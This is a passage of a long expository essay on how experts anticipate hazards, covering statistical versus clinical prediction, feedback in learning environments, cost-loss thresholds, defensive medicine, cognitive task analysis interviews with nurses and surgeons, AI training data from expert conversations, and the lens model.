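In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting outcomes such as success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Grove and Meehl later covered 136 comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that formulas almost always did at least as well as people. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and others found no difference in 65, while formulas were better in 63 and people were better in 8.

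Formulas have two advantages over people when cues are weak. Statistical analysis can find relationships too faint for people to notice, and a formula always gives the same answer to the same case, whereas people often don't. This consistency helps enough that a statistical model of a judge's past decisions can be more accurate than the judge. In the studies comparing formulas with clinicians, outcomes were hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies did not show clinicians missing strong cues that the formulas used. Formulas also do better than people in highly predictable work, where people's occasional lapses of attention are the main source of error.

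A formula needs a list of variables, a measurable outcome, and a large body of similar cases. Hospitals have all three for pulse and breathing rate, which is why early warning scores work. But their records have no field for a patient who has gone quiet since the morning. That is a reason to ask nurses what they notice, but it doesn't show that their impressions improve the prediction. The clinicians in Meehl's review also had information that the formulas lacked, and they still didn't predict better than the formulas. The sensible test is to add the nurse's cue to the formula and see whether the forecasts improve.

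### Why experience may not teach it

Kahneman and Klein's second condition, an adequate opportunity to learn from feedback, is the harder one for anticipatory judgment to meet. A driver who slows for the van passes safely whether or not a child is there, and on most days so does a driver who doesn't slow. Drivers get feedback they can learn from only when they haven't slowed and a child steps out.

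Children rarely step out from beside a van. If it happens at one van in 1,000, a driver who never slows has a 61% chance of passing 500 vans without incident, and each uneventful pass makes slowing down seem less necessary.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) described the same problem in ordinary work. Employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so they can't discover that they turned away good ones. Acting on a judgment can also create evidence that seems to support it. A waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers gives them better service, gets better tips and concludes that he was right. To test this, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which could cost him money. For the driver, the equivalent test would be to pass vans at full speed and record how often a child appeared, which nobody should do. Einhorn and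 Hogarth had earlier built a mathematical model of such situations, in which people with poor judgment could become and remain overconfident under a wide range of conditions.

Robin Hogarth later called environments like this "wicked", and those with plentiful, accurate feedback "kind". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue before making the forecast, and was always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

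Biased feedback can also make people too cautious. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly and so never learn that the bad result was a fluke. A driver who once had a scare outside a school might drive past it very slowly for the next 30 years, and other drivers might assume the driver knows of a danger there.

The problem is worse when the precaution changes what the expert sees afterwards. A pilot who turns back can telephone the airfield that evening and ask whether fog closed it, because turning back did not affect the fog. Weather forecasters are in the same position. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists them with expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as people who get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. The nurse is in a worse position, able to see the patient's progress but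 not to know how much the call to the doctor altered it. The driver is in the worst position, and will rarely go back to look behind the van.

#### Four ways to fill the gap

Near misses supply some of the missing evidence. A driver who brakes to a halt a metre from a child has learned that the van mattered, without anyone getting hurt. But people often draw the opposite lesson. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers and organisations count near misses as successes and feel safer after them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people become more careful if they see the event as a disaster that almost happened, but less careful if they see it as one that didn't happen. A near miss is therefore much more useful if somebody talks it through with the person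 afterwards.

People can also learn from accidents that happened to others. Fire commanders spend years discussing fires and imagining how they might have gone, and Kahneman and Klein count this as part of the commanders' experience. But accident reports are a biased sample. If most reports of injured children mention a parked vehicle, that may only mean most streets are full of parked vehicles. To learn whether the vehicle is a useful cue, someone has to count how often drivers pass one without an accident.

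Simulation can show learners what was behind the van even when they slowed down for it, which they would almost never find out on the road. Some evidence suggests that this sort of experience works. After Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch the outcomes of random processes one after another, the participants gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. But a simulator's designers decide which hazards appear and how often. Learners who meet a child behind every third van will become too cautious, and they won't learn about hazards the designers didn't think of.

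Those frequencies have to come from pooled records. The Mayo Clinic study described earlier covered more than 31,000 patient-shifts but only 76 transfers to intensive care, and one nurse would need many years to see that many. Pooled records also make it possible to compare patients whose nurses called for help with similar patients whose nurses did not. This is a rough substitute for the waiter's experiment, though the nurses who called may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. Records are probably the best of the four for checking whether a cue predicts harm, after which simulation is better for teaching it.

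### Whether the precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that harm will occur without the precaution, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Suppose first that the precaution is fully effective. Taking it costs *C* whatever happens. Doing without it costs *L* with probability *p*, which is an average of *pL*. The precaution therefore pays when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

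*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies this rule to people who use weather forecasts. If protecting against a storm costs a tenth of the damage it would do, people should protect themselves whenever its probability is above 10%, rather than wait until it is more likely than not. The loss can include suffering as well as money, but somebody has to put a number on it.

American negligence law contains the same rule. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. The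 court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear part of the loss. A court can therefore fault someone for omitting a precaution that no regulation listed. But Hand also wrote that the barge must not become the attendant's prison, and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

Few precautions work every time. If one prevents a fraction *e* of the expected loss, it saves *epL*, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). If slowing down prevents only 80% of the harm, the probability of harm must be a quarter higher to justify it than if it prevented all of the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a medical version of this threshold for patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many clots but can cause serious bleeding, so *C* includes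 injuries caused by the precaution itself. When the two harms matter equally to the patient, the drug is worth taking if the risk of a clot without treatment exceeds the risk of harm from treatment divided by the proportion of clots that treatment prevents.

#### When most alarms are false

Even good experts look unreliable when the hazard they guard against is rare. Suppose a hazard is present in one scene out of 1,000, and an expert takes a precaution in 90% of the scenes with the hazard and 5% of those without it. Over 100,000 scenes, the expert would take precautions in 90 of the 100 scenes with the hazard and 4,995 of the 99,900 without it. Only 1.8% of the precautions would be in scenes with the hazard, and a colleague who checked them one by one would probably conclude that the expert was imagining hazards.

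Whether the expert is worth copying depends on the stakes. The table gives the total cost over the 100,000 scenes, assuming each precaution costs 1 unit and always works, and the hazard always does harm if nobody acts.

| Loss each time the hazard strikes | Never act | Act when the expert does | Always act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,585 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 15,085 | 100,000 |
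| 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 205,085 | 100,000 |

With a loss of 50, the expert's precautions cost slightly more than they save. With a loss of 1,000, they cut the total cost by 85%, even though 98% of them are unnecessary. With a loss of 20,000, it is cheaper to act in every scene, because the ten hazards the expert misses cost more than the extra precautions. This expert is worth copying when the loss is between about 57 and 9,500 times the cost of the precaution. For smaller losses it is cheaper to take no precautions, and for larger ones it is cheaper to take them in every scene.

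Palmer and Richardson found a similar pattern in real forecasts of summer rain in Europe. A single forecast of rain or no rain was useless to people whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss. They would have done better relying on the average climate. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of people, because each person could decide how likely rain had to be before they acted. This is a good reason to ask experts how likely they think the harm is, as well as what they would do.

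The same calculation can be applied to the Mayo nurses' worry. Patients with a Worry Factor of 3 or 4 had a 2.6% chance of being transferred to intensive care. If a doctor's visit prevented half of the harm to these patients, it would be worthwhile whenever that harm was more than about 77 times as great as the burden of the visit. That seems likely for a patient in danger of dying, though the researchers did not measure how much harm the visits prevented.

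False alarms do further harm when the precaution depends on other people. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) value an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600. The shepherd boy should therefore shout if the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so up to 90% of sensible warnings could be false. But the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. If people ignore warnings that are often wrong, warning less often can work better. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, where the precaution costs very little and compliance falls in step with the warning threshold, the best threshold is about 58%. That figure assumes that every level of risk is equally common, and they found that raising the threshold gains little when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. A nurse who calls the doctor every night has to consider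 how the doctor will respond to false alarms, but the driver who slows for a van doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests, treatments or referrals mainly to protect themselves from blame or lawsuits. To an observer, this looks much like anticipatory judgment, because an experienced person is acting on a danger that has not appeared. The doctor may even be right that the danger exists.

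Suppose a patient with a headache has a one in 5,000 chance of a dangerous bleed in the brain. Finding the bleed early would spare the patient 1,000 units of harm, and a scan does the patient 1 unit of harm on average, counting radiation, money and the chance of a harmless finding that leads to more tests or even surgery. The expected benefit to the patient is 0.2 units, so the scan does more harm than good. Now suppose that a missed bleed would also do the doctor 1,000 units of harm, through legal trouble and guilt, while ordering the scan takes a moment and does the doctor 0.01 units of harm. The doctor's expected benefit is also 0.2 units, which is 20 times the harm to the doctor. A doctor who orders the scan for this reason has applied the threshold rule correctly, but to the doctor's own harms and benefits instead of the patient's.

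Experience tends to make this worse. A doctor remembers a complaint about a missed bleed for decades, but nobody can trace a cancer to a single scan done 20 years earlier. The most senior doctor in a department may have seen the most lawsuits, so anyone who copied that doctor's decisions would copy the fear of being sued along with the medical skill.

The remedy is to count the burdens on the patient, including those of the test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who could withhold treatment, test or treat at once. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two. When a doctor orders a test out of fear, the order is poor evidence that the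 test was right, although some of these tests will fall in the middle range and be justified.

### Choosing the experts

Outcomes are the best guide to who has good judgment, but a person's own safety record is weak evidence. If crashes happen at random, a driver who averages one every 20 years has a 61% chance of going a decade without a crash, and a driver who is twice as safe has a 78% chance, so a decade without a crash does little to distinguish them. It is better to give all the candidates the same recorded cases with known outcomes, as the hazard prediction tests do, and to count false alarms as well as hits, so that candidates don't score well just by being cautious.

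Consistency is easier to check. The organiser can repeat some of the cases unannounced a few weeks later and see whether each expert gives the same answers. Inconsistent answers add noise, which would make it harder for a learner to find the pattern in an expert's decisions. Consistent answers don't prove skill, though, because a driver who slows down for everything would also give them.

Researchers who study experts at work usually rely on colleagues' opinions to identify them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters saying that a fire would not have spread so far if one captain had been there instead of another. They think such opinions can distinguish highly competent people from mediocre ones with the same amount of experience. But colleagues who get the same poor feedback can make the same mistake, and the typhoid physician had an excellent reputation. Peer opinion is useful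 for drawing up a shortlist, which can then be narrowed using the recorded cases.

Years of experience matter mostly at the beginning. The Mayo Clinic reviewers agreed less often with first-year nurses than with more experienced ones, so it makes sense to exclude complete beginners. Beyond that, more experience helps only if the work provided feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced political experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is an even worse guide, because people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Experts can also be skilled at some tasks in their field and not others, so the recorded cases should be the kind the learner will face.

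### When good experts disagree

Two experts who act differently may agree about the danger. For example, two pilots may both put the chance of fog at 5%, but one has an easy diversion to another airfield and flies on, while the other does not and turns back. Someone who recorded only their actions would think that one of them had misjudged the chance of fog. It helps to ask each expert separate questions about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how burdensome the precaution would be and how well it would work.

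If they disagree about the probability, the disagreement affects the decision only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Estimates of 5% and 20% lead to the same decision when the threshold is 1%. If the disagreement does affect the decision, the experts can compare what they saw in the case, since one may have noticed a cue that the other missed. If they saw the same things and still disagree, they should use records of similar cases to settle the question. If there are no such records, averaging their probabilities is a reasonable stopgap, because it cancels some of the noise in each estimate.

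Expertise in spotting hazards doesn't settle disagreements about how bad the outcomes are. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in the treatment threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. Suppose an anticoagulant has a 2% chance of causing a serious bleed and prevents 80% of clots. A patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally should take it if the chance of another clot is above 2.5%. For a patient who minds a bleed twice as much, the threshold is 5%. If both have a 3% chance of another clot, the first should take the drug and the second should not, so a doctor who gave them the same advice would be wrong about one of them.

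Experts who score well on common cases sometimes keep disagreeing about a rare one, even when they have the same information and values. The most likely reason is that none of them has had enough feedback on that kind of case to learn which cues matter. It is better to record the case as unsettled, keep the range of their estimates, and take the precaution if it would be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate. Adopting the most senior expert's judgment or forcing a consensus would produce a confident rule without evidence to support it.

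## Drawing out the knowledge through interviews and observation

Once an organisation has found experts whose precautions are worth copying, it can ask them how they anticipate problems. This works for knowledge they use deliberately, such as the legal visibility limits a pilot checks before take-off, but it works badly for anything they do automatically, because they don't notice that they are leaving it out.

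Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, measured how much experts leave out when they teach. They filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck so the patient can breathe. They compared each lesson with a reference list of 46 steps.

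| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. They did best on what a student can see and worst on knowledge and decisions, which are invisible. The 73% is a rough figure, since the study covered only three surgeons and five decisions, but it is still discouraging for anyone interested in anticipatory judgment, which consists largely of deciding that a calm situation calls for action.

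Sullivan and colleagues then interviewed the same surgeons. When asked to describe the operation, the surgeons covered 44% of the steps, slightly more than the 40% or so they had covered in the lesson. Structured questions raised this to 66%. The average surgeon still left out a third of the list, so it makes sense to interview more than one. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes building a reference list for this operation from six expert trauma surgeons. The researchers interviewed each surgeon separately, sent each one a written account to correct, merged the accounts and asked all six to review the result. Trainees who learned from the list later performed the operation better than those who had the usual lesson.

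A list built from interviews contains only what at least one surgeon said. Knowledge that none of them could put into words does not count as an omission, so the real gap is probably larger. But a surgeon may also have skipped some steps because they seemed unnecessary.

The structured questions came from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and strategies behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) traces the term to the 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work. Older methods recorded what workers visibly did, so they missed more and more as the remaining work became more mental. A later review classified over 100 versions of cognitive task analysis, but a few account for most of the research on experts who anticipate danger.

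### The critical decision method

The best-established version is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989. The interviewer asks about one real incident instead of the work in general. A nurse asked about one sick baby on one night has to remember what that baby looked like, whereas a general question about how to spot a sick baby will probably get a textbook answer. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes through the incident and recommend that interviewers first learn the field's terminology and working practices, so that the expert can speak freely.

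*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the method to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a disease of very small newborns in which part of the bowel dies. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. The following incident is imaginary, but it uses signs that the nurses in the study described.

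**Choosing the incident.** Militello began by asking each nurse for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The expert must have personally made decisions that affected what happened. Suppose a nurse chooses a night shift with a baby born ten weeks early. The nurse tells the story from start to finish while the interviewer mostly listens. The interviewer then asks what happened before the story began, and learns that the nurse had looked after the same baby the previous night and so could compare the baby's condition on the two nights.

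**Building the timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back in the nurse's own words and asks for corrections. Together they mark the moments when the nurse's view of the situation changed. At midnight the baby's stomach held more undigested milk than usual. At two o'clock the belly measured slightly larger. At three the baby was paler and less active, and had begun to pause in breathing. At four the nurse called the doctor, who stopped the feeds. Some experts find it hard to pick out these moments. One research team helped emergency commanders do so by asking which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.

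**Probing cues and goals.** The interviewer now goes through the turning points one by one, asking what the nurse was looking at, thought was happening, was trying to achieve and considered doing instead. The nurse first says that the baby "looked off" at three o'clock. When the interviewer asks what had changed, the nurse remembers that the baby's skin had gone from pink to greyish and that the baby no longer squirmed during a nappy change. The interviewer also asks why the undigested milk at midnight did not lead to a call. The nurse explains that premature babies often digest slowly, so at that point the milk was only a reason to check the belly sooner than usual.

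**Asking "what if?"** Finally, the interviewer asks what a less experienced nurse would have done. The nurse thinks a beginner would have recorded each sign accurately, found a harmless explanation for each and continued feeding the baby. The interviewer then asks what the nurse would have done if the belly had grown but the baby had stayed pink and active. The nurse would have measured it again in an hour without calling anyone. This answer is one of the most useful in the interview because it suggests that the change in colour and activity led to the call, rather than the size of the belly.

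The researcher can then put the answers in a table.

| Time | Cue | Why it mattered | Likely novice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | More undigested milk than the night before | It could be slow digestion or the start of the disease | Recording the amount and waiting for the next routine check |
| 2 a.m. | Slightly larger belly | It was a second sign of trouble in the gut | Explaining each sign separately |
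| 3 a.m. | Greyer skin, less movement, pauses in breathing | Signs of infection had joined the signs from the gut | Treating the pauses as normal in a premature baby |
| 4 a.m. | Belly not yet hard or discoloured | Those signs come late, so their absence was not reassuring | Waiting for an unmistakable sign before calling |

Much of an interviewer's skill is noticing when an expert has used a general phrase such as "looked off". In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) gives an example from a study of which houses are worth burgling. Police officers relied on easy access through ground-floor doors and windows, while experienced burglars relied on whether there was an alarm. Klein points out that "easy access" could also include bushes that hide the burglar, or an upstairs window left ajar within reach of someone tall and athletic.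 Whether that window is a cue depends on the burglar as well as the house, which a simple list of cues would miss.

#### What the real interviews found

Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced and five less experienced nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each. The nurses described about 30 incidents. Two coders independently classified a fifth of the material and agreed well on which cues the nurses had mentioned, but less well on what the nurses had done.

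Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, and mostly concentrated on the gut. Militello sorted the signs into three groups and worked out how nurses combined them. One or two early gut signs, such as undigested milk or a growing belly, made an experienced nurse look for other signs. If two or more early gut signs appeared along with signs of infection, the nurse usually called a doctor or senior nurse. Any late sign, such as a hard belly or visible blood in the stool, meant the baby needed immediate attention.

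The nurses also described suspicions that proved wrong and cases they had missed. Including these was sensible because each early sign is likely to appear at some point in a premature baby's stay, and correct suspicions alone would make every sign look like a good warning. But the nurses chose which incidents to describe, so their accounts can't show how often each sign is a false alarm.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. The less experienced group had all been nursing for at least two years, which may have been long enough to learn the strategies. The study recovered useful knowledge that textbooks lacked, but it didn't show that this knowledge distinguishes the best nurses from competent ones.

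### Infections that nurses saw before the blood test

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of neonatal nurses is the best-known example of using interviews to uncover knowledge that experts could not state. In Kahneman and Klein's account, nurses in an intensive care unit could recognise that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. When the researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who applied general medical knowledge to a newborn could have mistaken a warning sign for a reassuring one.

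Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and used the findings to build a training programme. Militello adds that an independent group of nurses judged the material accurate, useful and specific. The cues are therefore unlikely to have been one ward's habit, but comparing them with later blood tests would provide stronger evidence than the nurses' agreement.

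Militello also describes a more recent project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which found tacit knowledge in how doctors assessed a sign that medicine already had a name for. The team interviewed 14 doctors about children with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and collected 23 incidents. One important cue was capillary refill, which is how quickly colour returns to skin after someone presses on it. The doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team had to make a separate inventory of the cues they used.

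### Shorter interviews and methods that avoid old memories

The critical decision method takes a lot of skill, and finding a suitable incident can be the hardest part for a new interviewer. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted a method that instructors and course designers could use themselves. Militello led the two-and-a-half-year project that produced one, called applied cognitive task analysis. Researchers can use its three parts together or separately.

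The *task diagram* gives an overview in about 20 minutes. The expert divides a task into three to six steps and says which need difficult thinking. An experienced driver might divide driving down a residential street into watching the road ahead, checking what is parked at the side, choosing a speed, and choosing a position in the lane. The interviewer would circle the second step and ask more about it.

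The *knowledge audit* collects short examples of different kinds of expertise instead of one long story. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018), in *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*, list its questions. One asks whether part of a situation has ever "popped" out at the expert when others did not catch it. Another asks about times when the expert's judgment differed from what the equipment indicated, which is a good question for a nurse whose patient has normal readings. The interviewer then asks which cues and strategies were involved in each example and why a novice would find that part of the job difficult.

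In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through an invented incident, on paper or in a simulator, and then answers questions about each important moment. This avoids relying on old memories, and researchers can give every expert the same case. It also suits latent hazards particularly well, because interviews about memorable events tend to miss routine anticipation. A driver who slowed for a van when no child was there, for example, has no incident to remember. The method's weakness is that the designers of the case have already decided which cues to include.

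To see whether beginners could use these methods, Militello gave graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve of them then interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters found the material they collected relevant and accurate, but these ratings are little evidence of how much the experts had left out.

The interviewer's relationship with the expert matters, as well as the questions. Gore and colleagues trained engineers at a company that makes petroleum additives to interview one another. Some of the interviews were short and lacked detail. In one, the answers were monosyllabic and at times condescending, although the person giving them was confident they had provided solid information. The participants attributed this to a perceived difference in seniority. A hospital that sends a junior nurse to interview a consultant may have the same problem.

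#### Thinking aloud and watching recordings

Interviewers can avoid some failures of memory by asking experts to say what they are thinking as they work. This is easiest when the task is slow. A pilot studying the weather can comment on the cloud base, but a driver approaching a van has only a second or two, and automatic steps may never be put into words. Talking can also interfere with the task. In the experiment described earlier, experienced drivers spotted hazards no better than novices while calling out random letters. Describing the road is more natural, so it may interfere less, but researchers should check that experts still perform normally while they talk.

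The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did much to develop the method, distinguished voicing thoughts from explaining them and considered voicing them much less likely to change how people think. So "keep talking" is a better instruction than "tell me why you slowed down", which invites the driver to construct an argument.

Another option is to film the expert's view of the task and play it back afterwards. This lets the expert concentrate during the task, and the film reminds them of details they would otherwise forget. But it also shows things they didn't notice at the time. A driver who didn't notice a van, for example, may see it in the film and sincerely but wrongly remember having worried about it.

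An eye tracker can narrow this down by marking on the film where the driver was looking. If the mark never came near the van, the driver probably wasn't responding to its details. If the mark rested on the van before the driver slowed down, the driver's explanation is more believable, though drivers can look straight at a hazard without recognising it. Stopping the film before it shows the outcome also helps keep the driver from explaining the decision by what happened next.

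### Do experts invent their reasons?

All these methods depend at some point on what people say about their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) argued that such reports are often plausible guesses. In one of its studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by qualities such as the knit. When asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

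The same thing could happen in an interview with a nurse. Suppose the nurse called the doctor because of the baby's colour but, knowing that the textbook emphasises belly size, sincerely gives that as the reason. A beginner who learns from the interview will measure bellies carefully and may overlook a baby who has turned pale. An AI system trained on the explanation could learn the same mistake.

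Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately, but argue that the interviews give researchers material from which to infer how someone decided. On this view, the nurse's memory that the baby had stopped squirming is more valuable than the nurse's theory of what led to the call, because the theory may be wrong even if the memory is right.

#### Recent cases and several experts

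Asking about a recent, specific incident makes those memories more reliable. It also lets researchers compare the story with the patient's notes, which would show when the belly measurement changed and when the doctor arrived. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, for instance, describes interviews in which ten specialists each discussed a recent complex case. Militello cites an older study in which people described their incidents the same way when researchers asked again after three and five months. This is reassuring about their memory for events, but it does not rule out invented reasons, because someone can repeat a wrong explanation consistently.

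Interviewing several experts helps remove individual quirks. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined interviews with a Delphi study to design sepsis training for student nurses. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers can also choose groups that are likely to differ. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease Clinical Decision Support System* describes interviews with heart specialists and emergency doctors about the same kind of patient, which aimed to find cues that less experienced staff might miss.

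However, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. Both groups seemed to draw on common beliefs about why people do things. Ten nurses who have read the same textbook could likewise agree on a wrong reason.

Brown and colleagues respond to the objection differently. They accept that experts may make up knowledge to justify a decision, but argue that this is a limitation only if the purpose is to establish exactly what happened and what the correct decision would have been. In their view, the purpose is to understand how the expert handled the incident, and how far to treat the account as true depends on the researcher's philosophical position. That may be reasonable for studying how managers make sense of their work, but it doesn't help anyone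 who wants to copy a precaution, because a learner who relies on the wrong cue will act at the wrong time.

#### Checking the account against behaviour

It is better to test whether the expert's decisions change when the cue does. If a driver claims to slow down because of parked vans, researchers can show the driver matching films of the street with and without the van. This paired control, described earlier, tests the driver's explanation as well as the skill. If the driver slows equally in both films, the van was not the reason, even if the driver sincerely believes it was. For the nurse, researchers could simulate cases that differ only in the baby's colour and see whether the nurse calls for help sooner when the baby is pale. They can also infer a rule from records of what experts did and see whether it matches the rule the experts describe.

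The Cincinnati team ran a broader check of this kind. They built simulated patients from the cues in their interviews and gave 18 doctors three sepsis cases each. The cases were evidently difficult, since the doctors recognised sepsis in only 19 of the 54 simulations. If the interviews had captured real expertise, the experienced doctors should have recognised it more often than the novices. Their odds were 2.6 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with a very large advantage for the experienced doctors or with none. The study was too small to confirm that the interviews had found what makes experts better.

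Interviews are still useful despite this objection. Some of the cues the neonatal nurses described weren't in their textbooks, so the nurses could hardly have been just repeating what they had read there. Interviews are a good way to find cues that nobody had thought to measure, but each cue still needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

### Interviews as training data for AI

Developers who want to teach a language model how an expert reasons face the same problem as the surgeons' students. They can pay experts to write out their reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought") as training data, but experts who write alone tend to skip whatever seems obvious to them. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) proposes that experts talk to a questioner instead.

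The questioner has to know enough to follow the conversation, but not so much that the expert's shortcuts seem obvious to both of them. When the expert jumps to a conclusion, the questioner asks about the missing step. For the most demanding questions, the questioner changes something the expert had silently assumed and asks whether the judgment would still hold, much like the "what if?" questions in the critical decision method. The two people record the conversation, transcribe it and edit it into separate examples. Zou and Xu estimate that an hour of conversation produces 10 to 20 examples.

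They tested the idea on judgments about fiction writing. Twenty examples came from conversations between an expert and a questioner, and another 20 came from the same expert writing alone. Three AI models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 40 on five qualities without being told which method had produced each one.

The conversations scored far higher for how natural the reasoning process seemed, averaging 4.80 against 1.30 for the expert's solo writing. Every example from a conversation scored higher than every one the expert had written alone, which is the largest possible effect size. The conversations also scored somewhat higher for how complete the reasoning was and how often it considered alternatives to what was actually the case, but these differences could have been due to chance. The expert's solo writing was significantly denser in information.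 Zou and Xu take this as a sign that people writing alone compress their conclusions into technical terms, while conversation preserves their hesitations and changes of mind.

The large difference in naturalness is not very informative, because edited speech would probably seem more natural than an essay even if both contained the same reasoning. A high naturalness score also doesn't show that the stated reasoning led to the judgment, since a fluent invented reason could score very well. Completeness is more relevant to anticipatory judgment, but the result for it was inconclusive.

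The setting was also about as favourable as possible. Zou and Xu were themselves the questioner and the expert, so they knew what the method was meant to achieve, and the expert had a stake in the comparison when writing alone. The AI judges could not see which method had produced an example, but they may have shared a taste for conversational prose. Fiction has no outcome, such as a blood test result or a collision, that could show whether the expert was right. The experiment compared texts, not the performance of models trained on them.

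Zou and Xu also argue that choosing the right two people matters more than refining the procedure, because drawing out tacit knowledge is itself a tacit skill. Militello's project instead assumed that a clear procedure would let beginners do useful interviews after a day's training. An experiment with a single pair can't settle which matters more. Researchers would need to vary both the people and the procedure, then compare how much each affected the knowledge they recovered.

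A language model could also ask the questions, which would make it much cheaper to interview hundreds of experts. It might also help where differences in status make people curt, as they did among the engineers. But a model trained on nursing textbooks could easily suggest a textbook reason when a nurse hesitates, and the nurse might accept it. Researchers could test such an interviewer by adapting the surgeons' study. They could assign experts at random to a human or an AI interviewer, and count how many steps on an independently prepared list each expert mentioned before the interviewer did.

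## Inferring the judgment from records of expert behaviour

Records of what experts did don't depend on the experts' own explanations, which can be wrong. A hospital chart, for example, shows when a nurse took a patient's pulse, even if the nurse couldn't say what prompted it. Researchers can therefore look for patterns that connect what experts could see with what they did, without interviewing them.

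### The lens model

The usual framework for this is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. It treats a person's judgment and the fact being judged as two separate functions of the same cues. Suppose a nurse examines 100 patients and rates from 0 to 10 how ill each will be the next day. The cues are breathing rate, skin colour and how much the patient moves. A researcher fits two regressions, which are equations that give each cue a weight and add up the results. One predicts the nurse's ratings, and the other predicts how ill the patients became. The nurse is accurate to the extent that the two sets of weights match.

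In 1964 other psychologists turned this idea into an equation:

*r* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √((1 − *Rₑ*²)(1 − *Rₛ*²))

- *r* is achievement, the correlation between the nurse's ratings and what happened. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- *G* is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the nurse weights the cues in the right proportions.
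- *Rₑ* is the validity of the cues taken together, or how closely their best weighted sum follows the outcome.
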